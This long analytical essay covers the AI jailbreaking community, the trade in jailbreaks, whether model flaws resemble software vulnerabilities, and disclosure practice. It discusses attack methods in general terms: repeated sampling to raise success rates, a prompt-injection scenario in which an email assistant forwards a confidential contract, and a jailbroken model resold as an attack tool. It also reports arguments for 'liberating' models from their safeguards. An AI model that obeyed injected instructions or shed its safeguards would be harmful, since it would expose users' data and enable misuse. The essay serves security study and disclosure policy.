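Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One would get absorbed for an hour or two at a time in something he hadn't meant to try. Another, who had done improvisational comedy, treated prompting, publishing and answering replies as a performance. Several played games with a fixed goal, such as getting the model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to turn the world into paper clips, and one set these games for his friends and family.

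Worry was also a motive. One man wanted to show that OpenAI did not have its model under control and that the model would break down against a clever opponent. He did not care whether people could make a chatbot say racist things, and several others also doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the worst danger. They worried more about misinformation, automated hacking and applications that an outsider could take over with a sentence. Money and status generally mattered less, though one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

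Interviewees got most of their methods from the community. They learned from Twitter, Reddit, Discord and TikTok, and professional red teamers from different companies shared an invitation-only group on Slack, a workplace chat service. Members of one professional team said they had started with an academic framework and then gone back to doing what everyone on Twitter was doing. Hardly anyone kept good records, which embarrassed several interviewees. Much of what the community knew was in screenshots, scattered notes and people's heads.

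### How far "non-malicious" can be trusted

The absence of malice has the weakest support of the five traits. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also say that they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks, and that a secret practice would not fit their definition of red teaming. This makes the trait partly true by definition. Someone who secretly jailbroke a model to write fraudulent e-mails would not count as a red teamer, so he could not be a counterexample.

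The sampling had a similar effect. The researchers started with the most visible posters, who then recommended people they knew. Of the 28 participants, 26 let the researchers thank them by name or pseudonym in the paper, which a fraudster would probably have refused. The interviews also took place when, as PiunikaWeb puts it, jailbreaking was mostly about getting ChatGPT to tell a joke it shouldn't, so a malicious user had less to gain than now.

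The study supports a narrower conclusion about people who attacked models in public during the first months. None of them admitted to wanting to do harm, and curiosity and fun explain most of what they did. They worked so openly that I see little reason to doubt them.

This does not apply to everyone who jailbreaks. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes jailbreaking by the far right. An attacker's motives also matter less once the attack is public. Someone may ask a chatbot for a methamphetamine recipe purely to see whether it will answer, and post the prompt out of the same curiosity, but the prompt works just as well for a reader who wants to make the drug.

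### Pliny, BASI and BT6

Pliny is the best-known jailbreaker and the one with the most developed ideology. Little else is publicly known about Pliny, who has always used a pseudonym and spoke on the podcast in a disguised voice. In the interview with VentureBeat, Pliny claimed to have started about nine months earlier, having never jailbroken anything before, which is hard to reconcile with having founded BASI a full year before. The name honours Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and naturalist who died after sailing towards the eruption of Vesuvius.

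Pliny gave several motives. Pliny intensely disliked being told "I can't do something" and enjoyed beating a company's researchers and resources. Pliny also hoped to convince people that safeguards are mostly futile and block useful things, such as songs, jokes and medical or financial analysis. Pliny wanted to remove the models' "chains", for the sake of transparency and free information, and to lower the chance of a future conflict between humans and sentient AI.

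"Liberation" therefore covers at least two separate causes. One is to free users from a company's restrictions, as the iPhone jailbreakers wanted to do, and people can support it while regarding the model as a mere tool. Another is to free the model for its own sake, or so that it will not one day resent us, which makes sense only if models have or will have interests of their own. Security hackers such as those at the L0pht had no equivalent of this second cause.

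Liberation is also in tension with the defence Pliny offers critics. When VentureBeat asked about people who find jailbreaking dangerous, Pliny replied that responsible red teaming is the best chance to find and patch harmful vulnerabilities, and that jailbreakers are helping the companies do their job. But someone who thinks the safeguards should go has no obvious reason to help repair them. The two positions are more consistent if jailbreaks are published to stop people from relying on safeguards that don't work. Pliny and a colleague, John V, argued roughly this on the podcast. They called guardrails security theatre, since openly available models are close behind the restricted ones, and said that real safety work happens in the physical world. A company that thinks its safeguards delay misuse would disagree, and a jailbreak can't settle the question because it shows only that a safeguard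 failed once.

BASI began as a few friends from Twitter who challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of customised chatbots. Pliny described its aims as teaching people to jailbreak, advancing research and gathering the wisest group of "AI incantors" to bring about a benevolent superintelligence. These aims are more ambitious than Bugtraq's, and it is hard to know how many of BASI's 40,000 members share them.

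The smaller collective, BT6, is more like a firm. According to Latent Space, it has 28 "operators", admitted in two groups after checks on skill and integrity. Latent Space also reports that members have a rule against taking an interest in projects whose data they can't release openly. They have turned down corporate work, and Pliny stayed out of an Anthropic contest in a dispute over terms. BT6's website lists 27 operators, more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities and over 160 years of combined experience. That averages about six years each, longer than ChatGPT has existed, so the total must include earlier work, probably in conventional security.

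The website also offers BT6's services to AI companies, other businesses and governments, with encrypted channels and "total discretion". This is in tension with radical transparency. A red team can protect a client's secrets and still publish its methods, but a client who pays for discretion will usually want some say over both. The group says it refuses clients who ask for too much, and it may well do so, but outsiders can't see what its members have agreed to leave out of their published work.

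### A contest winner and a forum leader

Valen Tagliabue took a more conventional route. According to HackAPrompt, which runs jailbreaking contests, he has a background in psychology and started in 2023. He won its first contest and a prize of more than $5,000, and later earned over $23,000 in an Anthropic competition, where he was the first to beat all eight challenges. He now tests models full-time and helps leading companies make them safer.

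HackAPrompt tells this story under an invitation to "launch your career", so it has reason to choose a successful contestant, and the page doesn't show how many others found work. Few people could have lived on Tagliabue's prizes alone in those years. Still, his training in psychology is suggestive. It would have been odd preparation for finding security holes in Windows, but it suits attacking AI models through conversation.

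Joey Melo moved in the opposite direction, from conventional security into AI. In March 2025 he won a contest run by the security company Pangea by getting a model to reveal a password, and Pangea then hired him, IT Brew (2025) reported. When CrowdStrike, a larger security company, bought Pangea, he became a principal researcher there. He told SecurityWeek that as a child he had altered the files of the game Counter-Strike to rename characters and change their speed, and that he now makes AI systems do what he wants without touching their code.

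David McCarthy has ties to both jailbreakers and the professionals who worry about them. He led r/ChatGPTJailbreak for nearly two years, until Reddit closed it, and now teaches jailbreaking on the course platform Maven. In his profile there, he distinguishes red teamers, professionals who attack AI in order to fix it, from jailbreakers, who attack it "for reasons too numerous to count". He describes himself as a jailbreaker by origin, borrowing a Batman villain's line about being born in the darkness.

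In *AI Jailbreaking for Everyone*, the notice for a free lesson, McCarthy (2026) concedes that some people mainly want to subvert safety for its own sake, which is franker than calling jailbreakers "non-malicious". He also argues that jailbreaking isn't inherently bad and that professional red teamers need the skill. He has a course to sell, and a respectable reputation for jailbreaking would help him sell it. But he also ran the largest jailbreaking forum described here for nearly two years, and saw far more jailbreakers than the researchers who interviewed 28 of them.

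### The trade in jailbreaks

Some people sell jailbreaks that others post for fun. Open Measures, an organisation that tracks threats across online platforms, has studied where jailbreakers gather, and its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios described the findings in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. In his account, jailbreaking was once a niche interest and now has a division of labour. Newcomers discover methods and tools on the anonymous message board 4chan, people develop them together on Discord, and sellers do business on the messaging service Telegram. X is a place to advertise and often links to Discord servers, though Aliapoulios called this last point his subjective impression.

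The scheme is plausible, but it doesn't show that the same people move from one stage to the next. It also isn't always clear what they are selling. IT Brew's example from Telegram is a man offering data stolen from a company, with no mention of a jailbreak. A jailbreak prompt is also a poor thing to sell, because the first buyer can copy it and give it away, and the model's maker may block it within days.

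Other evidence does point to a trade in jailbreaks and in products made with them. *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* (Stevens) reports jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 on forums, in Telegram channels and direct messages, and in conversations that resembled a marketplace. According to Stevens, early prompts often didn't work, and users have since moved to more elaborate methods. Bitsight sells threat intelligence, so it gains when customers think the threat is growing. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller called Trim who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken versions of Anthropic's model. A tool is easier to sell than a prompt because it keeps working and the buyer may never see the jailbreak inside it.

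Neither selling nor breaking rules puts someone outside the community. BT6 and Tagliabue both sell, and almost everyone in the community breaks rules. IT Brew points out that a person can break an AI company's policies safely and legally, which is part of why criminals are hard to pick out. Even Trim's product belongs to a familiar category, the penetration-testing tools that companies buy to attack their own systems. Using the same tools becomes criminal when the target hasn't agreed to the attack.

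I think membership in the community is best judged by what a person does with the answer, or knowingly helps someone else do with it. A hobbyist who extracts a drug recipe, posts the prompt and does nothing more with the recipe belongs to the community. Someone who uses the answer to defraud people does not, even if he learned the method on the same server. This distinction is clear enough for judging people but of little use for controlling information, because criminals can use a public jailbreak as soon as it is posted, and a moderator who bans every known criminal can't stop the next one from reading it.

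Reddit avoided the problem by closing r/ChatGPTJailbreak to everyone. Hobbyists lost a meeting place, and anyone at the AI companies who used the forum to learn what needed fixing lost a source of information. The closure had much less effect on people who were already trading on Telegram.

### Beside the hackers of the 1990s

The most obvious difference from the 1990s scene is that it is easier to start. Members of the L0pht bought their own equipment and needed years of technical knowledge, whereas a jailbreaker needs only an account and a language the model understands. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 participants in which people without special training jailbroke models, though those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than two million real conversations, some from jailbreaking communities, and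 found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. Their measures, such as variety of vocabulary and compressibility, capture how elaborate a prompt is but would miss the ingenuity in a short, simple one.

The skills differ accordingly. Contributors to Bugtraq read code and wrote programs, while the jailbreakers talk about intuition, creativity and practice. Latent Space's summary of the podcast even describes the work as "99% intuition and bonding with the model". But successful people are not always good judges of why they succeed, and because trial and error is so easy here, some of the intuition may be persistence. The difference in skills may also be shrinking. BT6 advertises expertise in networks and conventional software alongside its prompts, and attackers have more use for these older skills as companies connect models to e-mail, files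 and other programs.

Many hackers in the 1990s dropped their pseudonyms when paid work appeared, but Pliny has found contract work without giving one up. Tagliabue, McCarthy and Melo use their own names, as did most of the people in the interview study. Early jailbreakers usually had less to hide than hackers who had learned by breaking into other people's computers.

AI jailbreakers share some of the ideology of the full-disclosure movement in computer security. Both groups distrust companies that ask to be taken at their word, and both believe outsiders should be able to see what is broken. But full disclosure was supposed to get flaws fixed, and some AI jailbreakers would be sorry if companies fixed the flaws they find, which makes them more like the iPhone jailbreakers.

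Criminals were close to both the hacking and jailbreaking scenes. The older hackers answered suspicion with labels such as "white hat" and "black hat", but these labels don't fit jailbreakers well. Breaking into a computer was a crime whatever the intruder did next, so a hacker could show good faith by staying out of other people's machines. A jailbreaker has less evidence of good faith to offer, because he typically types into a service he is allowed to use, and any serious harm comes later and may be someone else's doing.

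The AI scene has had a much easier time with employers than the earlier hackers did. In 1998, five years after Bugtraq began, companies were still too scared to talk to the L0pht. In the winter of ChatGPT's release, the people breaking language models already included Microsoft and Google staff, and companies were looking for professionals to do the same work. The earlier hackers deserve some of the credit. By 2022 technology companies knew what penetration testers were and had probably hired a few, so they did not need an event like the L0pht's Senate testimony to persuade them that people who break things can be useful.

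## Whether a weakness in a model is like a bug in software

A company that hires a jailbreaker to do a penetration tester's job is assuming that a jailbreak resembles a hole in a piece of software. Much of the case for outside hackers rests on the same assumption. The argument runs as follows:

1. Security hackers and AI hackers both find weaknesses that the maker missed.
2. Both can report what they find.
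3. The maker can then fix it.
4. So both make the product safer.

In computer security, such a weakness is called a vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which issued the advisories that Bugtraq's readers complained about, defines a vulnerability as anything about a system that lets someone break its security policy, even an unwritten one. The argument depends on five properties of a textbook vulnerability. It has a location, such as a line of code that fails to check the length of user input. The maker can reproduce the failure by repeating the same steps. It breaks a rule that the owner has stated or would obviously endorse. The maker can patch it without touching the rest of the program. Security staff can catalogue it with a number and a severity score. Some software flaws lack one or two of these properties, but many of the flaws that AI hackers report lack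 most of them.

### Whether there is a rule to break

Calling something a weakness requires a standard. In security the standard is usually uncontroversial, since hardly anyone thinks a stranger should be able to read a bank's customer records. With models, even researchers who set out to test a written rule can write requests that don't break it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier study had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models,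 so many of those successes involved requests that did not clearly break the policy.

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that many harms are matters of social judgement. They point out that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. Social media companies had the same difficulty. Their early moderators worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down", and platforms that relied on their own employees often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI red teams have inherited much the same list of concerns, including hate speech, sexual content and misinformation, and many were also first staffed by employees.

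On this view, a tester who flags a joke as hateful is judging what people should have to put up with, not discovering a defect as a programmer does when she finds an unchecked input. A tester from another country might disagree, and running the prompt again won't settle the matter. Gillespie and colleagues therefore want social scientists to study who makes these judgements and under what conditions. The report described in Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* goes further and recommends involving the public.

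The conditions matter partly because the work can be unpleasant. A tester may have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker, write what that person would write and then read the model's reply. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. They acknowledge that there is little research on red-teamers, so they rely on what is known about content moderators.

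Their essay reports no new data, and its objection applies much better to some harms than to others. People disagree about which jokes about religion are acceptable, but almost nobody wants a chatbot to give working instructions for making a nerve agent. Security rules are human decisions too. Under the rules for cataloguing software flaws, something counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. AI companies can likewise write down what they forbid and invite people to test whether their models comply, although a tester who finds a violation hasn't shown that the rule is a good one.

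### What a report can point to

A security researcher can often tell the maker which part of a program failed. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security, AI and legal specialists, explain why this is harder with a model. A model's weaknesses generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training method, so developers often can't predict them before training. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI and security red-teaming to merge, reply that some conventional software is also opaque, for example when its maker keeps the code secret. But that maker can still read the code, while a model's developers may be unable to say why a prompt worked even though they have every parameter.

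An AI hacker's report usually describes a symptom, giving a prompt and the model's answer. If two hackers send in prompts that look different, the model's maker may not know whether they have found two flaws or the same one.

The maker may also have known about the general weakness already. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, imagined issuing a formal vulnerability number for a well-known way of fooling models that classify images and other data. They predicted that the researchers who had found it would be confused, because their field had known about it for years. Similarly, a company that releases a chatbot today knows that people will jailbreak it. An outsider who finds a particular prompt that works has made a useful discovery, but a smaller one than the first premise suggests.

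### Three times in a hundred

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Suppose a prompt gets a forbidden answer 3 times in 100. The chance that it fails 50 independent tries in a row is 0.97^50, or about 22%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 78%. In general, a prompt that works with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A maker who tests the prompt once will therefore probably conclude that it doesn't work, even though an attacker who tries it 50 times will probably succeed.

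Researchers have misjudged jailbreaking methods by overlooking how many tries each one was given. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score came from drawing 392 answers to each request and submitting the most promising one, while the lower score came from drawing a single answer. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

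They also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They put the 160 requests described above to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model from Meta, 50 times each, with its word choice set to be unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although a different judge scored the answers. Many of the requests were harmless, so the 83% is poor evidence that the model was dangerous. It better supports the view that a jailbreak should have to outperform simple repetition before anyone calls it clever.

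The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success. If a jailbreak works on 3% of attempts across a hundred different requests, it may work 3% of the time on each of them, or it may always work on three and never on the other 97. Fifty tries at each request would raise the success rate to 78% in the first case and leave it at 3% in the second. The maker most needs to know which case applies, and can't tell from a report that gives only the average.

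Attackers also face limits that are not included in the formula. The maker may notice someone sending the same dangerous request 50 times and close the account. The attacker must also recognise a good answer. That is easy if he wants an insult, but a novice who wants a chemical recipe may have no idea which answers would work.

Testers also have trouble recognising success, and often leave the marking to another model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce forbidden answers half the time. An automated judge marks both with 80% accuracy but makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and the second system wrongly appears safer.

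All this makes it hard to tell when a company has fixed a jailbreak. Suppose the company retrains the model, tries the prompt 20 times and gets 20 refusals. If the jailbreak's success rate were still 3%, there would be a 54% chance of this result. The company would need about 100 refusals in a row to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. If retraining did cut the rate to 0.3%, an attacker with 50 tries would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, but one with 500 tries would be back at 78%.

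Some software bugs also come and go, for instance when they depend on the timing of two processes, but an engineer who finds the cause can often remove the bug altogether. For a model, "fixed" makes more sense as a claim about how much effort an attack takes. A maker could say that the method now succeeds less than once in 1,000 tries, on a stated set of requests and rewordings, and report how many harmless requests the change blocks. The maker would also need to renew the claim. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out that red-teaming has to be repeated, especially after a major revision of the system.

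### Numbers and severity scores

Security staff track vulnerabilities by their CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. MITRE, a research contractor, runs the scheme and lets other organisations issue numbers. Spring and colleagues report that the scheme began in 1999 with about 1,500 entries and had about 140,000 by August 2020. A shared number lets people who have never met work on the same problem. If a scanning program finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a machine, it can look up CVE-2017-9788 and prompt the administrator to update. US government agencies that must patch all "known" vulnerabilities usually take that to mean those with a CVE number.

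A separate scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10. In the version that Spring and colleagues used, the scorer answers eight questions. Four concern how easy the attack is, such as whether it works over a network and whether the attacker needs an account. The other four concern the damage, including whether it spreads beyond the vulnerable part and whether it exposes data, corrupts it or blocks access to it.

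Spring and colleagues applied both schemes, CVE and CVSS, to a flaw in models trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters. An attacker who controls the input can make such a model misclassify it. Under the CVE rules, the flaw seemed to qualify for a number, but a single number would have covered an enormous range of products, and nobody knew how to fix the flaw. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and because the model might be steering a car, the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. Nearly every model would get the same score, so it doesn't help in deciding what to repair first.

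They then considered numbering individual models. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used systems for detecting people in images. A specific model is easier to catalogue than a mathematical method, but they noted that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would have open entries as soon as it was released. Some of CERT's analysts preferred to treat such flaws as a general category of weakness. The paper ends without a recommendation.

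Sinha and colleagues propose using categories and numbered entries together. Computer security already distinguishes a type of mistake, such as failing to check the length of an input, from an instance of it in a particular browser. Likewise, a jailbreaking technique could be a category, and its success against a particular model could be an entry. This seems sensible, though Musser and colleagues point out that some companies retrain their models continually and others run many locally adjusted copies, so an attack or its fix may not carry over from one version to another. Severity also needs a separate measure, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks.

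Even an imperfect catalogue of weaknesses could prevent some from being repeated. Sinha and colleagues mention researchers who told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. Giving flaws CVE numbers can work when a model's owner and purpose are clear, as with CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID. Apple said it had dealt with the flaw by improving Face ID's machine-learning models.

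### Repair

Security specialists distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or less damaging. A software maker can often issue a fix by changing a few lines. Musser and colleagues warned that patching a model may mean expensive retraining, may make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and may be impossible. They expected developers to keep running systems with known weaknesses and to rely more on mitigation. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 report was a mitigation, and it led to more harmless work being flagged.

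A mitigation doesn't have to involve the model. Spring and colleagues suggested countering the T-shirt by making people on the site wear a uniform, or by using infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed one. Majumdar and colleagues add that whoever applies a remedy should check that it hasn't created a new problem.

Conventional computing also has flaws with no fix. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers block known attacks and add layers of defence to make new ones harder, and AI companies can do the same. But Spectre is famous partly because it is unusual, whereas researchers have studied doctored images that fool classifiers for more than a decade with little progress towards a fix.

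AI companies have an advantage over the software makers of the 1990s when a model runs on the company's own computers, because a new classifier can protect every user at once, without waiting for administrators to install it. They are at a disadvantage when anyone can download the model, because they can't recall the copies.

### Hidden instructions in agents

Prompt injection is closer to a classic security flaw than jailbreaking is, especially when the target is an agent, meaning a model that can act through other programs. Suppose a company's assistant can read and send e-mail, and a stranger sends it a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the latest contract. If the assistant follows the instruction, the stranger obtains a confidential document without permission. That would break the company's rules however he did it, so objecting to it doesn't require a theory of harmful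 speech.

The flaw can also be roughly located, at the point where the application passes a stranger's text to a model that can send documents. Without retraining the model, the developer can make the assistant ask before it sends files outside the company, or deny it access to contracts while it reads strangers' mail. The application has an owner and a version, so the flaw can have a CVE number. It can also be sensibly scored with CVSS, since the attack works over a network, requires no account and exposes confidential data. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they put proper controls around them. Such controls help much less against a jailbreak, because the harm is often the forbidden text itself and the attacker is the user who receives it.

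A weakness in a model is still not quite like a bug in software. The hidden instruction may work only 3 times in 100, though the stranger can improve the odds by sending 50 e-mails. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, by sending the database its command and the user's text separately. Language models don't allow this separation. The developer also can't simply tell the assistant to ignore instructions in e-mails, because its user may want it to work through a list of tasks from her manager. Tighter permissions limit the damage but make the assistant less useful.

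### One field or two

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of security red-teaming, roughly a specialised branch of it, and agents are their best examples. Most AI products, they say, are models inside many layers of ordinary software, so a team should test both. Security teams also have methods that AI testers lack, such as profiling a likely attacker's goals and resources before choosing what to test. Security already covers the internet, cloud computing and household devices that go online, and they see no reason why it could not also cover AI. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, similarly treats the practice as a subset of a kind of testing that software engineers have used for more than four decades, and advises against starting from scratch.

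The position paper's main evidence that the fields work separately is the review of 168 papers, in which no security team attacked an AI component. Six of the review's seven authors also wrote the position paper, so the review is not an independent check. It also covers only published work. Security firms have good reason not to publish what they do for clients, and some may have attacked AI components in that work.

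The case for joint teams is still strong, but it doesn't show that the flaws are alike. Sinha and colleagues claim that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the easiest way in. But two flaws can be equally useful to an attacker and need different expertise to fix. They also recommend consulting psychologists and sociologists about social harms. This advice would probably improve testers' judgements, but it would not give them a rule to test against on contested questions.

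The maker of a model usually can't eliminate jailbreaks but can make them rarer or harder to carry out. How much safer this makes the product depends on who is attacking it and whether the next working prompt is as easy to find as the last. Cutting the success rate from 3% to 0.3% will stop most casual attackers who try for ten minutes, but it will do much less to stop someone who has written a script to automate the attempts.

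## Disclosure to the maker, the public or the state

Someone who finds a working jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, and when. Hackers and software makers argued about this through the 1990s and eventually settled on a compromise in which the maker hears first and the public later. People who report flaws in AI systems have inherited this compromise. But it works best when the maker can fix the product, and the maker of a model often can't fix it completely. In June 2026 a report about one model also reached the US government, and the public lost access to it for 19 days.

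### Three policies and their assumptions

Full disclosure, the practice on Bugtraq, means telling everyone about a weakness at once. The case for it assumes that some attackers already know about the weakness, that the maker would ignore a private report, and that users can do something with the information before a patch arrives, such as switching off a feature. These assumptions were reasonable for much 1990s software. Where they are false, publication mainly helps attackers who didn't already know about the weakness.

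Non-disclosure means the finder never publishes. He may tell nobody, as Antisec recommended, or tell only the maker and promise to stay silent. This makes sense if others are unlikely to find the same weakness, if everyone who knows about it can keep quiet, and if publication would help attackers more than defenders. Governments sometimes practise it too, because a spy agency can use an unpatched hole. Anthropic cites the US government's position that responsible disclosure of a new vulnerability serves the national interest in the vast majority of cases, which leaves room for keeping some vulnerabilities secret.

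In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The argument for it depends on the maker being able to fix the weakness in the time allowed, the maker working faster under a deadline, and few attackers finding the weakness independently before publication. Without a deadline, the finder never publishes if the maker never finishes a fix, and the policy becomes, in effect, non-disclosure.

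### The deadlines that settled in software

CERT, which had frustrated Bugtraq's readers by leaving out details, in 2000 adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the maker had a patch. Project Zero, a team at Google that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, gives makers 90 days to issue a patch. If they do, the team now waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that customers have time to install the patch. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

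These periods are conventions, and slightly different numbers might work as well. But a fixed number saves the finder from bargaining with every maker and makes it harder for a maker to treat the date as a personal threat. The extra 30 days are there because customers are slow to install patches. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of how quickly vulnerable machines receive patches, found that the median share of patched machines was at most 14% when exploits came out.

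Governments have since written the practice into their rules. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt one (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee also point out that following the procedure helps a finder show good faith if a company threatens legal action. AI researchers have sometimes used the software deadline unchanged. The team that got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data told OpenAI privately and published only after 90 days.

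### What publication does to makers and attackers

The dispute over full disclosure is partly about facts that researchers can measure. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) framed it as a question of whether publishing a flaw leads software makers to release patches and whether it leads attackers to exploit the flaw.

The evidence on makers favours publication. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Disclosure made makers 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source makers were faster than the rest. Makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled, perhaps because CERT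 had better contacts with them and sent a useful analysis with its reports.

Finders chose which flaws to publish immediately, so the comparison was not an experiment. If they mostly chose flaws they expected the maker to be slow to fix, the comparison would understate the effect of publication. If they published the most alarming flaws first, it might overstate the effect, unless the measure of severity captured the difference.

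Attacks are harder to count, because many victims never notice them. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities with public exploits. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, they found that criminals get a critical head start when exploit code comes out before the patch. Customers did not patch faster when the exploit came first. SC Magazine reported that they had patched a median of 46.3% of systems after three months in those cases, compared with 49.1% when the patch came first. After a year, the figures were 67.8% and 70.6%.

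These results are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues, who measured how fast makers write patches, not how fast customers install them. Publication seems to speed up the writing of patches without speeding up their installation.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a maker would take 60 days to fix a flaw reported privately, and 31 days if the finder published at once. Let attackers do damage d per day while the flaw is secret and k × d per day once it is public. The total damage before the fix is then 60d with secrecy and 31kd with publication, so publication is better only if k is below 60/31, or about 1.9. k may be close to 1 for a flaw that criminals already use widely, but it could be enormous for one that nobody else knows about. Finders set deadlines to get some of the speed of publication while keeping daily damage at d for as long as possible.

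For jailbreaks, k is often large, because the prompt is the whole attack. A security advisory can name a faulty program and tell administrators what to switch off without including an exploit, but anyone can paste in a jailbreak that has been published in full. Users gain little in return, because they can't change their own settings to stop a chatbot from helping a stranger make a poison. Prompt injection fits the old argument better, since a business that learns its assistant follows hidden instructions can immediately stop it from reading strangers' e-mail.

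### Nowhere to send a jailbreak

Coordinated disclosure also requires a developer that accepts reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

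Google offers buttons in its product for marking an answer as unsafe, but users can only object to a single answer, not describe a method, and they get no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. By his account, he received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a finder who gets no response can't agree a publication date with the company.

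A company may prefer not to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue its developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in better reporting channels, as Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Still, other researchers have found similar gaps. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the large developers, and concluded that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software flaw reporting. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

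### One report to every developer

In 2025 Longpre and co-authors proposed a system for reporting flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose AI. Finders would submit reports in a standard form. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept safety problems as well as security holes. A shared service would pass each report to every developer with an affected model.

A jailbreak written for one company's AI model often works on its competitors' models too, whereas a bug in a web browser usually affects only that browser and any others that share its code. Majumdar and colleagues describe how a shared disclosure centre could use tags to route jailbreak reports. Meta would subscribe to reports tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to everything tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

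Longpre and colleagues have since built a version called FLARE-AI. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports with other organisations in some way. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most forms asked only for the model's name. Developers wanted to know the exact version and how the finder had accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. The researchers also found little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws that might affect them.

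A finder who uses FLARE-AI first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A finder who answers yes to the last question gets advice on which authority to contact, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the finder fills in six to 30 fields, then downloads the report or sends it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, which makes it a less attractive target for someone looking for unpatched flaws.

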